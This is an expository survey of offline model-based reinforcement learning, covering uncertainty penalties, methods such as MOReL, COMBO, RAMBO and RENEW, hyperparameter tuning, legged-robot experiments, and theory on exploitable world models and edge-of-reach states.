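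Several methods try to compare settings from recorded data alone. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates the return of a fixed policy from data that another policy collected, for example by fitting a value function to the recorded transitions. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fellows, Wibault and colleagues, 2025) notes that the main earlier study of this approach overestimated values substantially in several domains and needed real interaction to tune the evaluation method. Newer evaluation methods still have this tuning problem. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) finds that the best value of its main setting varies between environments, and treats choosing that value from offline data as a separate problem.

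An easier option is to use a number that training already produces. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a paper on deciding how long buses should wait at stops, first picks its settings by simulating the "real environment". It then tries a safer procedure, which selects the policy whose value function gives the highest average estimate at the end of training. This would be a poor way to choose λ, because value estimates are often inflated, and those learned from penalised rewards fall as λ rises.

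*Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (2026) builds a stand-in environment from recorded data, which predicts outcomes from the most similar recorded transitions, and runs the whole learning algorithm there with each candidate setting. However, the chosen setting is for an agent that will then learn in the real environment and can correct its mistakes there, unlike a policy trained offline with a badly chosen λ.

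Fellows and colleagues offer the most complete offline procedure, which they call TOReL and which can tune MOPO and MOReL. It begins with the model and its uncertainty estimate, using a quantity called the posterior information loss. For an ensemble that predicts bell curves, this loss has two parts:

I = E + V

E is the squared error of the ensemble's average prediction, and V is the variance between the networks' predictions, both scaled by the predicted noise. The procedure searches for settings that make E + V small and keep E and V roughly equal. If E is much larger than V, the networks' predictions are closer together than their accuracy justifies. Balancing E and V therefore helps put u on the right scale before anyone chooses λ.

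Next, TOReL picks the settings for policy training. It runs each candidate policy in the different networks and selects the one with the highest median return. Using the median partly protects against exploitation, since a policy that exploits the errors of one network gains little in the others. For methods such as MOPO, Fellows and colleagues expect this median to rise and fall with the real return, but not to equal it.

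Fellows and colleagues prove that a small information loss limits how far a policy can fall short of the best one. But with γ = 0.99, the bound exceeds the largest possible shortfall once the information loss I is above about 0.003. The proof also requires I to be small for the behaviour of every policy, whereas in practice E comes from recorded transitions. E would miss the heater's safety switch, which the old thermostat never triggered. Fellows and colleagues acknowledge that value estimates are unavoidably biased where the data cover little of the environment, although V should rise there as a warning.

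In experiments, TOReL matched or beat off-policy evaluation and was competitive with tuning by real episodes. A companion method that also predicts the real return had less than a quarter of the average error of off-policy evaluation. The researchers tested that method on datasets they had collected to cover a broad range of behaviour, which favours any check based on recorded data. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* avoids choosing λ by removing the penalty.

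### Penalties for a walking robot

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, show how narrow the usable range of λ can be. They trained policies for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, to walk at a commanded speed. Their environment model is a recurrent network that reads the last 32 time steps and feeds five separate output networks, or heads, whose disagreement is u. Each imagined rollout lasts 100 steps, or two seconds of walking.

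With the penalty weight λ at 0.5 or below, the trained policies earned high rewards in the model, but outside it the robot often collided with things or failed to walk at all. With λ at 2.0 or above, the robot stood still or made small, useless movements. With λ at 1.0, it learned to walk. Finding the value that worked required runs outside the model, because the policies with the smallest penalties looked good inside it.

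Li and colleagues also compared their method with others on a humanoid, the four-legged ANYmal and a robot arm. Without the penalty, policies for the two walking robots fell and collided. For the arm, exploitation was less of a problem when the data covered enough of the task. They then trained a policy on about an hour of data from a real ANYmal, some 180,000 transitions, and the robot walked using that policy. They still warn that λ may need adjusting for each task.

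Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, reproduced the penalised training in simulation with their own implementation and 6 million transitions. They plotted the reward for following the commanded speed in both the model and the simulator, for several values of λ. Without a penalty, the policy earned more in the model but visited more uncertain states. As λ increased, the gap between imagined and simulated reward shrank, and so did the imagined task reward. A smaller gap alone therefore doesn't justify a larger λ. A robot that stands still may have almost no gap, because the model correctly predicts that it will earn very little.

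Zymla and colleagues mainly wanted to reduce the computation needed to train the environment model. Such models learn by predicting many steps ahead from their own predictions, and early in training the later steps are mostly wrong. Their method stops each practice prediction once the heads disagree by more than a threshold, with a minimum of 4 steps and a maximum of 32, so the predictions become longer as the model improves. This needed 72% fewer prediction steps than always predicting 32 steps ahead, and the error over 160 steps was slightly lower (0.389 compared with 0.429). Replaying the same schedule of lengths without using the uncertainty worked equally well, so the benefit came from the gradual lengthening. Training the model this way made no clear difference to the policies trained in it.

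An independent audit of the released ANYmal model helps explain why a single λ is hard to choose. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) found that the heads' disagreement ranked prediction errors very well, with a correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps, but was far too small. To cover 68% of the actual outcomes, as a correct standard deviation should, it had to be 6.6 times larger at the first step and 31 times larger at step 100. A larger λ can correct a constant factor but not one that grows, so if λ is right for the first step, the penalty at step 100 is nearly five times too small.

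Part of the reason is that the heads share 89% of their parameters, which limits how much their predictions can differ. The released code also feeds the average prediction back to all five heads at every step, which hides how their separate errors would accumulate. When Singh let each head continue from its own predictions, the share of outcomes within one standard deviation at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. Singh also noticed that the paper defines u as a variance, while the code computes a standard deviation. The paper's first author confirmed that the standard deviation was intended. Anyone who copied λ = 1.0 and the printed formula would deduct a tenth of the intended amount where the standard deviation is 0.1.

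Too large a penalty can teach a robot to fall over immediately, which is worse than standing still. Singh trained new models whose heads disagreed more than those of the released one, and kept the penalty the same. In one of them, the average imagined episode shrank from 228 steps to 1 over 2,000 policy updates, because the policy learned to end it immediately. This makes sense if the deduction exceeds the reward. For example, if each step earns 1 and loses 1.5, falling over at once gives a discounted return of −0.5, while walking on indefinitely gives −50 with γ = 0.99. Singh traces part of the failure to mistakes in training the new models, but the incentive to fall exists in any task where a failure ends the episode and stops the deductions.

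## What can be changed instead of the reward?

A reward penalty makes the model's doubtful predictions less attractive without changing them. If the heater's model wrongly predicts a warm room at full power, the learner could instead end the rollout at that step, lower the estimated value of full power, or train the model to predict a worse outcome there. It could also use the prediction less often in training, or correct it.

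### Ending the rollout

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. In the theory, a pair is known if the model's total variation error there is guaranteed to be at most α. Every unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, which the policy can never leave and which gives a low reward at every step. In practice, Kidambi and colleagues train four networks and call a pair unknown if any two of their predictions differ by more than a threshold. The rollout then ends with one large negative reward.

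Suppose a policy can stay in familiar states and get a reward of 0.5 per step, a return of 50 with γ = 0.99. It could also take one uncertain step that gives no reward but leads, according to the model, to a region with a reward of 1 per step. That path has a predicted return of 99. If a soft penalty deducts 10 for the uncertain step, the path still scores 89 and the policy takes it. MOReL ends the rollout at that step if the disagreement is above the threshold. Even if HALT gives a reward of 0 instead of a negative one, the path scores 0, so the policy stays in the familiar states whatever reward the model predicts for the far region.

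If the model is right about the uncertain step, the policy gives up 49 in reward by avoiding it under MOReL. If the step really leads to a region with no reward, the policy loses 50 under the soft penalty, and only a deduction above 49 would have prevented the mistake. One wrong transition can affect all later rewards, which is why the theoretical λ in MOPO is as large as 99. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes MOReL's rule as a penalty of r_max above the threshold and zero below it. But the loss of all later rewards is what keeps the policy from crossing, since a single deduction of r_max, which is 1 here, would not be enough.

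When disagreement is below the threshold, MOReL is more permissive than a reward penalty. For example, if the disagreement is 0.9 at every step and the threshold is 1, MOReL deducts nothing, while a penalty with λ = 1 reduces the return by 90.

Kidambi and colleagues prove that the return in the modified model can exceed the real return by at most 2γr_max α/(1−γ)², assuming that the starting states are known. With γ = 0.99, r_max = 1 and α = 0.01, this is 198, as loose as the bounds for MBPO and MOPO. The cost of stopping depends on the first step T at which the best policy would enter an unknown pair:

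2r_max E[γᵀ]/(1−γ)

This is 73 if T is 100 and 1.3 if T is 500, so unknown territory matters little if the best policy reaches it late. Kidambi and colleagues also show that no offline method can do much better in the worst case.

In one experiment on Hopper, rollouts ended when disagreement between the learned models passed a threshold, with no extra negative reward. The thresholds tested were multiples of the largest disagreement on the recorded data.

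| Threshold | Return in the modified model | Real return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,315 | 2,082 |
| 0.2 | 2,480 | 3,244 |
| 0.5 | 3,075 | 3,360 |
| 1 | 3,543 | 3,596 |
| 5 | 3,246 | 3,028 |
| None | 3,656 | 2,810 |

With strict thresholds, the modified model underestimated the policy, and the frequent sudden endings made training harder. Without a threshold, the model overestimated the policy by almost 850.

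Stopping alone was enough here because Hopper's rewards are mostly positive, so ending an episode early is a loss. For the heater, every reward is negative, and a HALT state that pays 0 would be the best state of all. The same caution applies to *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, which ends rollouts with a reward of zero. (*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* also truncates rollouts by uncertainty, but without penalising the policy for it.)

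### Lowering the value

COMBO needs no estimate of the model's uncertainty. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, a paper with the same first author as *MOPO*, instead change how the value function learns. At each update, COMBO chooses the Q that minimises

β(E_ρ[Q(s,a)] − E_D[Q(s,a)]) + ½E_f[(Q(s,a) − target)²]

The first term lowers the values of state-action pairs from imagined rollouts (ρ) and raises those of pairs from the dataset (D), and the coefficient β sets how strongly. The second term is ordinary bootstrapping on a mixture of recorded and imagined transitions, where f is the recorded share.

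If Q can take a separate value for every pair, the solution is

Q(s,a) = target − β(ρ(s,a) − d(s,a))/d_f(s,a)

where ρ, d and d_f are the pair's frequencies in the imagined data, the recorded data and the mixture. Suppose full power makes up 20% of the imagined data and none of the recorded data, and f is one half. Full power is then 10% of the mixture, and its value falls by β × 0.20/0.10 = 2β. If 40% power makes up 10% of the imagined data and 30% of the recorded data, its value rises by β. Repeated over many updates, this works like a reward penalty with (ρ − d)/d_f in place of u, except that it can also be a bonus.

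The deduction doesn't depend on the size of the model's error. Full power loses 2β even if all the networks make the same prediction, so COMBO guards against the heater's hidden safety switch, which an ensemble would miss. But 70% power also loses 2β if it is absent from the data, even if the model predicts its effect perfectly.

For a large enough β, the learned value of a policy, averaged over starting states, is no higher than its true value. Individual states may still have values that are too high, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the necessary β may be large. (*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* lowers values differently, by being pessimistic over several value functions.)

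COMBO did best on tasks that required behaviour not found in the data. These included MOPO's two tasks and a new one, in which a robot arm had to close a door after learning from data about opening it. The table gives success rates for the door task and average returns for the others.

| Task | COMBO | MOPO | MOReL | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-jump | 5,309 | 4,017 | 3,229 | 741 |
| ant-angle | 2,777 | 2,531 | 2,660 | 2,473 |
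| Closing the door | 98.3% | 65.8% | 42.9% | 36.7% |

Yu and colleagues attribute COMBO's gain over MOPO and MOReL partly to poor uncertainty estimates, since MOPO's estimate, u, predicted the model's errors badly on the first two tasks. They also tried a direct combination of CQL and MBPO, which lowers the values of unfamiliar actions only at recorded states. It earned 809 on ant-angle, while COMBO, which also lowers values at imagined states, earned 2,765, so lowering values at imagined states matters.

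COMBO also works with camera images. On a door-opening task with expert data, it succeeded 96.7% of the time, while LOMPO, which uses an uncertainty penalty, never succeeded. The two methods did about equally well on a walking task.

However, β can be as hard to choose as λ. On Walker2d medium, COMBO scored 1.9 with β = 0.5 and 81.9 with β = 5. On HalfCheetah medium-replay, it scored 55.1 with β = 0.5 and 9.3 with β = 5. To choose a setting without using the real environment, Yu and colleagues pick the one with the lowest E_ρ[Q] − E_D[Q] at the end of training. This rule picked the better β on all nine datasets for which they report both scores.

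### Training the model as an opponent

A *robust Markov decision process* has a set of possible environments instead of one, and the aim is to find the policy with the best return in the worst of them. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, apply this idea to offline learning. Their method, RAMBO, aims to solve

max over π of min over T̂ in M of V(π, T̂)

V(π, T̂) is the return of policy π in the model T̂, which here predicts both the next state and the reward. The set M contains every model that stays close to the one fitted to the data:

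E_D[D_TV(T̂_fit(s,a), T̂(s,a))²] ≤ ξ

The average covers only recorded pairs, so a model in M must agree with the fitted one where there are data but may predict anything elsewhere. If the real environment is in M, the worst-case return cannot exceed the real return. Earlier theory, which RAMBO builds on, also shows that with enough data the resulting policy is nearly as good as any policy whose behaviour the data cover.

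A reward penalty can be derived from a milder version of the same game. Suppose that at each step an opponent takes control of the next state with probability u(s,a) and always picks the worst one, with value V_min. Otherwise the model's prediction holds. The target for the value function is then

r + γE[V(s′)] − γu(s,a)(E[V(s′)] − V_min)

With rewards between 0 and r_max, the difference in the last bracket is at most r_max/(1−γ). Replacing it with this maximum gives the penalised reward r − λu with λ = γr_max/(1−γ), the same constant as in MOPO's derivation. So the penalty represents a milder worst case, in which the opponent controls only a fraction u of the outcomes. MOReL's theory corresponds to an opponent with full control above the threshold and none below it.

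The fixed λ makes the penalty harsher than the game. Suppose γ = 0.99, values range from 0 to 100, and u = 0.05. If the predicted next state is worth 60, the opponent lowers the target by 0.99 × 0.05 × 60 = 2.97, while the penalty with λ = 99 lowers it by 99 × 0.05 = 4.95.

RAMBO has no u. Finding the worst model in M exactly is impractical, so Rigter and colleagues replace the limit ξ with a fixed trade-off and train the model to minimise

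w V(π, T̂) − E_D[log T̂(s′,r|s,a)]

The second term rewards the model for predicting the recorded transitions. The first lowers the policy's return, with a small weight w of 0.0003. Its gradient resembles REINFORCE's, except that it changes the probabilities of outcomes instead of actions:

∇V = E[(r + γV(s′) − Q(s,a)) ∇log T̂(s′,r|s,a)]

The bracket is positive when an imagined outcome is better than expected, and the update then lowers the probability the model assigns to that outcome. Training alternates between updating the policy with SAC and updating the model against it. In the heater example, the model's predicted room temperature at full power would gradually fall, because no recorded transition constrains that prediction. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2025) also sets up a two-player game, but the opponent is a second policy instead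 of the model.

This gradual pessimism can make training easier. Rigter and colleagues built a one-step task with four separate bands of recorded actions, whose average rewards were 0.5, 1, 1.25 and 1.5. COMBO lowers its value estimates between the bands from the start, and in one run its policy got stuck on the 1.25 band. RAMBO's estimates were too high at first and fell later, which gave the policy time to reach the best band. Over 20 runs, RAMBO averaged a reward of 1.49 and COMBO 1.41.

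RAMBO is also sensitive to w. Setting w too high can make training unstable and the values extremely negative, while setting it too low hardly changes the model. On Hopper medium, the opponent raised the score from 47.5 to 92.8. On Walker2d medium-replay, the best score was 85.0 without the opponent (w = 0), and adding the opponent at the same rollout length lowered it to 62.1. The best setting had no opponent on four of the twelve locomotion datasets, so RAMBO's published scores on those four come from runs without adversarial training.

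### Comparing the published scores

Each of these papers reported a higher D4RL average than the earlier ones, but their test conditions differed. Rigter and colleagues point out that the original MOPO and COMBO scores come from the older "v0" datasets, while MOReL's come from the "v2" datasets, which contain better behaviour.

| Method | Average over 12 datasets | Data | How the authors chose settings |
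|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 36.7 | v0 | real returns |
| MOReL | 64.4 | v2 | real returns |
| COMBO | 66.8 | v0 | offline rule |
| RAMBO | 68.9 | v2 | best of three by real returns |
| RAMBO, tuned offline | 65.5 | v2 | offline rule |

Kidambi and colleagues compared MOReL's score of 64.4 with MOPO's published scores, which gave MOReL the advantage of better data. COMBO had worse data than MOReL, and its settings were chosen without using real returns. When RAMBO's settings were also chosen without real returns, using a rule that favors low and stable value estimates, its score fell by 3.4 points. That drop is larger than the gap between COMBO and MOReL.

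The scores of the older methods also depend on who ran them. Rigter and colleagues give MOPO a score of about 34 on the v2 datasets, using results from another paper, while the retrained MOPO in Chen and colleagues' list averages 70.3, more than RAMBO. These averages therefore cannot show whether changing the model or the value function works better than penalising the reward.

Comparisons within one paper are more informative. Without the opponent but with the same rollout lengths, RAMBO's average fell from 68.9 to 57.9. None of the four methods did well on the six AntMaze datasets, where a four-legged robot has to navigate a maze. MOPO and MOReL scored 0 on all six, RAMBO averaged 11 and COMBO 23, while CQL, which uses no model, averaged 51. Rigter and colleagues suggest that model-based policies may be too aggressive and run into walls.

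### Weighting the imagined data

Sijia Li, Xinran Li and colleagues (2026), in *Puzzle it Out*, keep the predicted rewards and use uncertain transitions less often. Their environment model, LOGO, is for tasks in which several agents act together. It predicts what each agent will observe next, then combines these predictions into a prediction of the whole state. A separate part of the network predicts the whole state directly, and the distance between the two whole-state predictions, u, measures the uncertainty.

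The probability of drawing an imagined transition for training is proportional to

exp(max(C − u, 0))

where C is a constant. With C = 3, a transition with u = 1 appears 37% as often as one with u = 0, and one with u = 3 or more appears 5% as often. Because LOGO compares two predictions from one model, it took about a quarter of an ensemble's time or less in their tests.

Sijia Li and colleagues argue that a penalty does harm when the model already underestimates the reward. If the true reward is 1.0, the prediction is 0.7 and the penalty is 0.5, the learner trains on 0.2, so the error grows from 0.3 to 0.8. Weighting leaves the prediction at 0.7. On medium-quality data from three simulated robots, each controlled by several agents, learners trained with weighting earned more reward than those trained with a penalty.

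| Robot | Weighting | Reward penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,302 ± 189 | 1,133 ± 166 |
| Ant | 1,441 ± 6 | 1,245 ± 7 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,805 ± 56 | 2,539 ± 74 |

The 95% intervals overlap for Hopper but not for the other two, although a different λ might have narrowed the gap.

The argument is weaker for the errors that a policy exploits, because training selects overestimated rewards. In the ten-action example, the chosen action has a true reward of 1.0 and a predicted reward of 1.77. Drawing that transition less often slows learning, but the learner's estimate still moves towards 1.77. Weighting can help if more reliable transitions nearby pull the estimate down, but it does not provide a lower bound on the return. LOGO has other protection because its learning algorithm is a multi-agent version of CQL that also keeps the policy close to the actions in its training data.

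### Correcting the model

These methods leave the model's mistakes in place or, in RAMBO's case, replace them with pessimistic ones. Since an offline learner can't collect new data to correct the mistakes, *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes asking people instead. People can often spot a mistake, such as an object passing through a wall, even if they couldn't demonstrate the right behaviour themselves.

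The person compares two short imagined sequences and says which is more realistic. Asking which does better at the task could make exploitation worse. In a maze, for example, a route that cuts through a wall may reach the goal in 3 steps instead of 7, and a person judging success might prefer it.

Let ℓ(σ) be the log-probability that the model assigns to the transitions in sequence σ. The method treats the model as if it predicted the person's answer:

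P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = 1/(1 + exp(ℓ(σ₂) − ℓ(σ₁)))

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.2 to stopping at the wall and 0.6 to passing through it. It then predicts a 25% chance that the person will find stopping more realistic. If the person chooses stopping, training raises its probability relative to passing through.

One such answer contains little information. When Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained models from scratch on small puzzles, they needed about a million answers to do as well as with 1,000 recorded transitions. RENEW therefore starts from a trained model and asks mostly about states where three networks disagree, recalculating the disagreement after each round. With 100,000 answers on a 3 × 3 sliding-tile puzzle, it cut the prediction error from 1.32 to 0.21, while questions about randomly chosen states cut it to 0.42. On the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, RENEW lowered the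 error from 0.038 to 0.026, while random questions raised it to 0.043.

The test closest to repairing exploitation used mazes. Each network first learned from 500 transitions, and the model then received 1,600 answers. The table shows the percentage of transitions the model predicted correctly.

| Maze | Before | Random questions | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
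| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

RENEW did less well on two control tasks with continuous states, where two imagined outcomes are often nearly the same. In the main comparison, random questions gave lower errors than RENEW on both tasks. When each question compared eight outcomes instead of two, which left far fewer training updates, RENEW did better on both.

All these experiments used answers from a program that had access to the correct next state, so they don't show how well people would do. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also measured only the model's errors and trained no policies on the repaired models. At 94.9% accuracy, about one transition in twenty is still wrong, and a policy may need only one gap in a wall to exploit the model. RENEW would also be unlikely to find the heater's safety switch. The networks' predictions for full power are similar, so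 people would seldom be asked about that setting, and a person who had never heard of the switch would find a warm room realistic.

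## Would a more accurate model make penalties unnecessary?

According to the theory behind MOPO, a more accurate model would make penalties unnecessary. If the model is perfect and the uncertainty u is zero everywhere, the policy with the highest predicted return is also the best policy in the real environment. Methods that reduce the model's errors, like RENEW, should therefore gradually remove the need for a penalty.

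Two results complicate this answer. A proof shows that almost any remaining error makes the model rank some policies in the wrong order, and that a small error can greatly reduce performance when the effective horizon is long. In an experiment, researchers replaced the learned model with the true simulator. The penalties vanished, as expected in theory, but most of the trained policies performed much worse.

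### Models that rank policies in the wrong order

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitation by comparing policies in pairs. Let J(π) be the real return of policy π and Ĵ(π) its return in the model. The model is *exploitable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, for which

Ĵ(π) > Ĵ(π′) and J(π′) > J(π)

In the ten-action example, the model ranks an unfamiliar action, with a predicted reward of 1.77, above the familiar action, which is actually better. An inflated prediction alone does not meet the definition. If every other action were worth less than 1.0 and the model predicted this correctly, the prediction of 1.77 would still be wrong, but the policy would choose the right action.

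The paper's main theorem shows that the model is exploitable on any set of policies that contains an *open subset*, which is a region where every action probability can change slightly in any direction without leaving the set. The theorem excludes two cases. In a *trivial* pair, the model or reality gives every policy the same return. In an *equivalent* pair, the model and reality rank all policies identically, including ties.

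By the theorem, a model either ranks all policies correctly or reverses the order of at least one pair. So if a model's only known fault is that it gives two policies the same return when one is really better, it must also put some other pair in the wrong order.

The proof compares gradients, which show how the return responds to small changes in the policy. Suppose a heater policy uses full power with probability p in the morning and q in the evening. The model predicts that the return rises by 3 per unit of p and by 1 per unit of q, but it actually rises by 1 per unit of p and by 2 per unit of q. The model correctly predicts that increasing either probability raises the return. But if p goes up by 0.01 and q goes down by 0.01, the predicted return rises by 0.02 while the real return falls by 0.01, so the model ranks the old and new policies in the wrong order.

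A change like this exists if the two gradients point in different directions at even one policy in the open subset. Otherwise, they point in the same direction throughout the subset. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, the return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities. The paper uses this to show that if the gradients point in the same direction throughout a small region, they do so everywhere. All policies then rank in the same order in the model as in reality, so the two are equivalent, a case the theorem excludes.

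Restricting training to good policies does not avoid the problem, because the theorem also holds for the set of all policies whose return is within any fixed distance of the best. It holds for almost deterministic policies too. However, a reversed pair may do little harm. Among policies whose real return is within 0.1 of the best, choosing the wrong one lowers that return by at most 0.1.

Penalties do not remove these reversals either. The theorem covers any two return functions that are neither trivial nor equivalent, including the penalised return and the real one. A penalty often ranks a good but uncertain policy too low, as it did with the eleventh action in the earlier example. A valid penalty does guarantee that no policy scores above its real return. A penalised model can therefore be exploitable in the formal sense and still prevent a policy from being chosen because of an inflated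 score.

### How reward hacking differs

In *reward hacking*, a policy scores well because the reward function is badly chosen. Suppose the heater's reward depends on one sensor's reading, and the policy learns to blow warm air at the sensor while the rest of the room stays cold. The policy would still do this with a perfect model, which would predict the reading correctly. In model exploitation, the reward function is right but the model's predictions are wrong, so a better model can help.

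The two problems have the same formal structure. Joar Skalse and colleagues defined reward hacking in 2022 as a reversal between two reward functions in one environment, and proved that it is unavoidable on policy sets with an open subset. Their proof relies on writing the return as

J(π) = Σ R(s,a)F(s,a)

where F(s,a) is the discounted number of times that the policy visits a state and action. For a given policy, two reward functions use the same visit counts, so both returns are linear in the same numbers. Two environment models give the same policy different visit counts, and the proof no longer works. The gradient argument in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* avoids this difficulty and covers both problems.

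The results differ when the policy set is a finite list. For reward functions, a mild condition guarantees that some pair ranks the list differently without reversing the order of any two policies, but models have no matching guarantee. The paper's counterexample has two states, each with one action that earns 1 and one that earns 0. One policy always takes the action that earns 1, another never does, and a third does so in only one of the states. Every possible model ranks these three policies correctly, so no two models rank them differently. A short list of candidate policies can therefore be completely safe, but nobody has found a simple condition that identifies the safe lists, and according to the paper, one probably doesn't exist.

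### The safe horizon

Small reversals may not matter, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also defines a version with a tolerance ε. A model is *ε-exploitable* if it prefers one policy by more than ε while the other is really better by more than ε:

Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π′) > ε and J(π′) − J(π) > ε

Assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the model's largest total variation error at any state and action. The paper proves that no set of policies contains such a pair if the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is at most

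H(ε,δ) = ((1+ε) + √((1−ε)² + 4ε/δ))/2

This is the *safe horizon*. The proof uses an earlier result about the error in the return of a single policy. If h is the effective horizon, that error is at most

B = h − h/(1 + (h−1)δ)

Suppose the model predicts that one policy's return is more than ε higher than another's, when it is actually more than ε lower. The model's errors on the two returns must then add up to more than 2ε. They can add up to at most 2B, so this can happen only if B is larger than ε. The safe horizon is the value of h at which B equals ε.

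With ε = 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. An error of δ = 0.01 gives a safe horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 gives 101. A model that is a hundred times more accurate allows a horizon only about nine times as long. For the heater's ten-minute steps, the horizon increases from just under two hours to nearly 17 hours.

This slow growth depends partly on keeping the tolerance fixed. With a horizon of 11, returns range from 0 to 11, so a tolerance of 1 is 9% of the range. With a horizon of 101, it is 1%, which is a much stricter requirement. If the tolerance is instead 10% of the range, the same bound gives a horizon of about 12 steps for δ = 0.01 and about 1,112 for δ = 0.0001, so the horizon grows almost in proportion to the accuracy.

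No better formula is possible without further assumptions, because the paper constructs an environment that reaches the limit. For example, suppose a heater gives a reward of 1 per step while it works and 0 after it breaks permanently. It has a safe setting and a risky one, which has a 1% chance of breaking it at each step. The model swaps the two settings, so its error is never more than 0.01. With γ = 0.99, always using the safe setting returns 100, and always using the risky one returns about 50.3. The model predicts a higher return from the risky setting, so a policy that follows the model loses 49.7, about half the possible return. This loss can actually happen, unlike the gap of 198 that the bounds for MBPO and MOPO allowed for the same error.

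Most models do less harm than the worst case allows. The paper compares its bound with the largest actual reversal in two exploitable examples, where γ is 0.9 and returns lie between 0 and 10. One model had an error δ of 0.81, a bound of about 8.8 and a largest reversal of 0.66. The other had a smaller δ of 0.64 and a bound of about 8.5, but its largest reversal was 4.35. The worst-case error is therefore a poor guide to how much a particular model misleads a policy.

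The theorem also has limits that matter for the methods in earlier sections. It applies only to finite sets of states and actions. Because δ is a maximum, one bad prediction is enough to make it large. If the heater's model assigns probability 1 to a warm room at full power, but the hidden safety switch always prevents it, δ is 1 and the safe horizon for ε = 1 is two steps, however accurate the model is elsewhere. The theorem does not imply that training will find a reversed pair, but the selection effect from the ten-action example is the reason to expect that it often will.

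### States whose values are never corrected

The second result concerns a failure that can occur even if the model makes no errors. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 paper by Anya Sims, Cong Lu, Jakob Foerster and Yee Whye Teh, attributes this failure to short rollouts. MOPO's theory assumes that imagined rollouts run for the full length of a task, but in practice they often last only one to five steps.

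In the heater example, the failure would develop as follows.

1. The recorded room temperatures never exceed 21 °C, and the heater can warm the room by at most 1 °C per step. Imagined rollouts start from recorded states and last five steps.
2. A room at 25.5 °C can therefore appear only as the last state of a rollout. Sims and colleagues call such a state *edge-of-reach*, because some policy can reach it at the final step but no policy can reach it earlier.
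3. Training updates the value of a state and action when the rollout contains the outcome of that action. The rollout stops at 25.5 °C, so training uses the value of this state in the target for the state before it but never updates the value itself.
4. The value network still produces an estimate for 25.5 °C. Suppose it gives −5, while the true value is −40. If the step before earns −6 and γ is 0.9, the target is −10.5 when it should be −42.
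5. If staying at 20 °C is worth −12, the policy now prefers to overheat the room. More rollouts don't correct the mistake, because none of them continues from 25.5 °C.

The values can also grow without limit. One network estimates all the values, so raising its estimate for a state just inside the edge usually raises its estimates for states at the edge too. Suppose the estimate at the edge is always 5% higher than the value one step inside. With γ = 0.99, each round of updates multiplies the inner value by 0.99 × 1.05, or about 1.04, even if the reward is zero. After about 475 rounds, a value of 100 grows to 10 billion.

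Sims and colleagues first tested this explanation in a simple environment, where an agent moves around a plane and each action is added to its position. They used the true transitions and changed only the length of the rollouts, from 30 steps to 10. The policy improved for about 25 rounds of training, then began to move towards positions it had not tried. After about 160 rounds, it reached the edge-of-reach states, and its estimated values kept rising. The final policy moved towards an arbitrary point at the edge, regardless of the reward.

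They then repeated the training with the correct values filled in only at the edge-of-reach states. This changed the values at just 0.4% of the states used in training, but the policy succeeded. The repair is impossible in practice because it requires knowing the correct values, but its success is good evidence that these states caused the failure.

### Training with the true dynamics

In their main experiment, Sims and colleagues used nine of the D4RL locomotion datasets. They replaced the learned model with the MuJoCo simulator, so every imagined transition and reward was correct. They kept the short rollouts from recorded states. Because this left no model error, they set every uncertainty penalty to zero. This makes MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE the same algorithm, so one set of results covers all three.

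The table compares MOBILE's usual scores with the scores under the true dynamics. It also includes RAVL, the paper's proposed remedy.

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | Penalty methods, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
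| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |
| Average | 96.7 | 38.5 | 93.8 | 96.0 |

Five of the nine scores for the penalty methods fell below 20. The HalfCheetah scores mostly did not drop sharply, and neither did the HalfCheetah medium-replay score when Yu and colleagues removed MOPO's penalty.

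The failure does not contradict MOPO's theorem, because the theorem assumes that training finds the policy with the highest return in the model, and here it did not. With a perfect model and full-length rollouts, training would be ordinary reinforcement learning in a simulator and would need no penalty. Combining a perfect model with very short rollouts is therefore somewhat artificial, but it matters to anyone who improves a model and keeps the old training settings. In another test on Walker2d medium-expert, Sims and colleagues gradually moved the model from the learned version towards the true one, and MOPO eventually failed even though they retuned λ.

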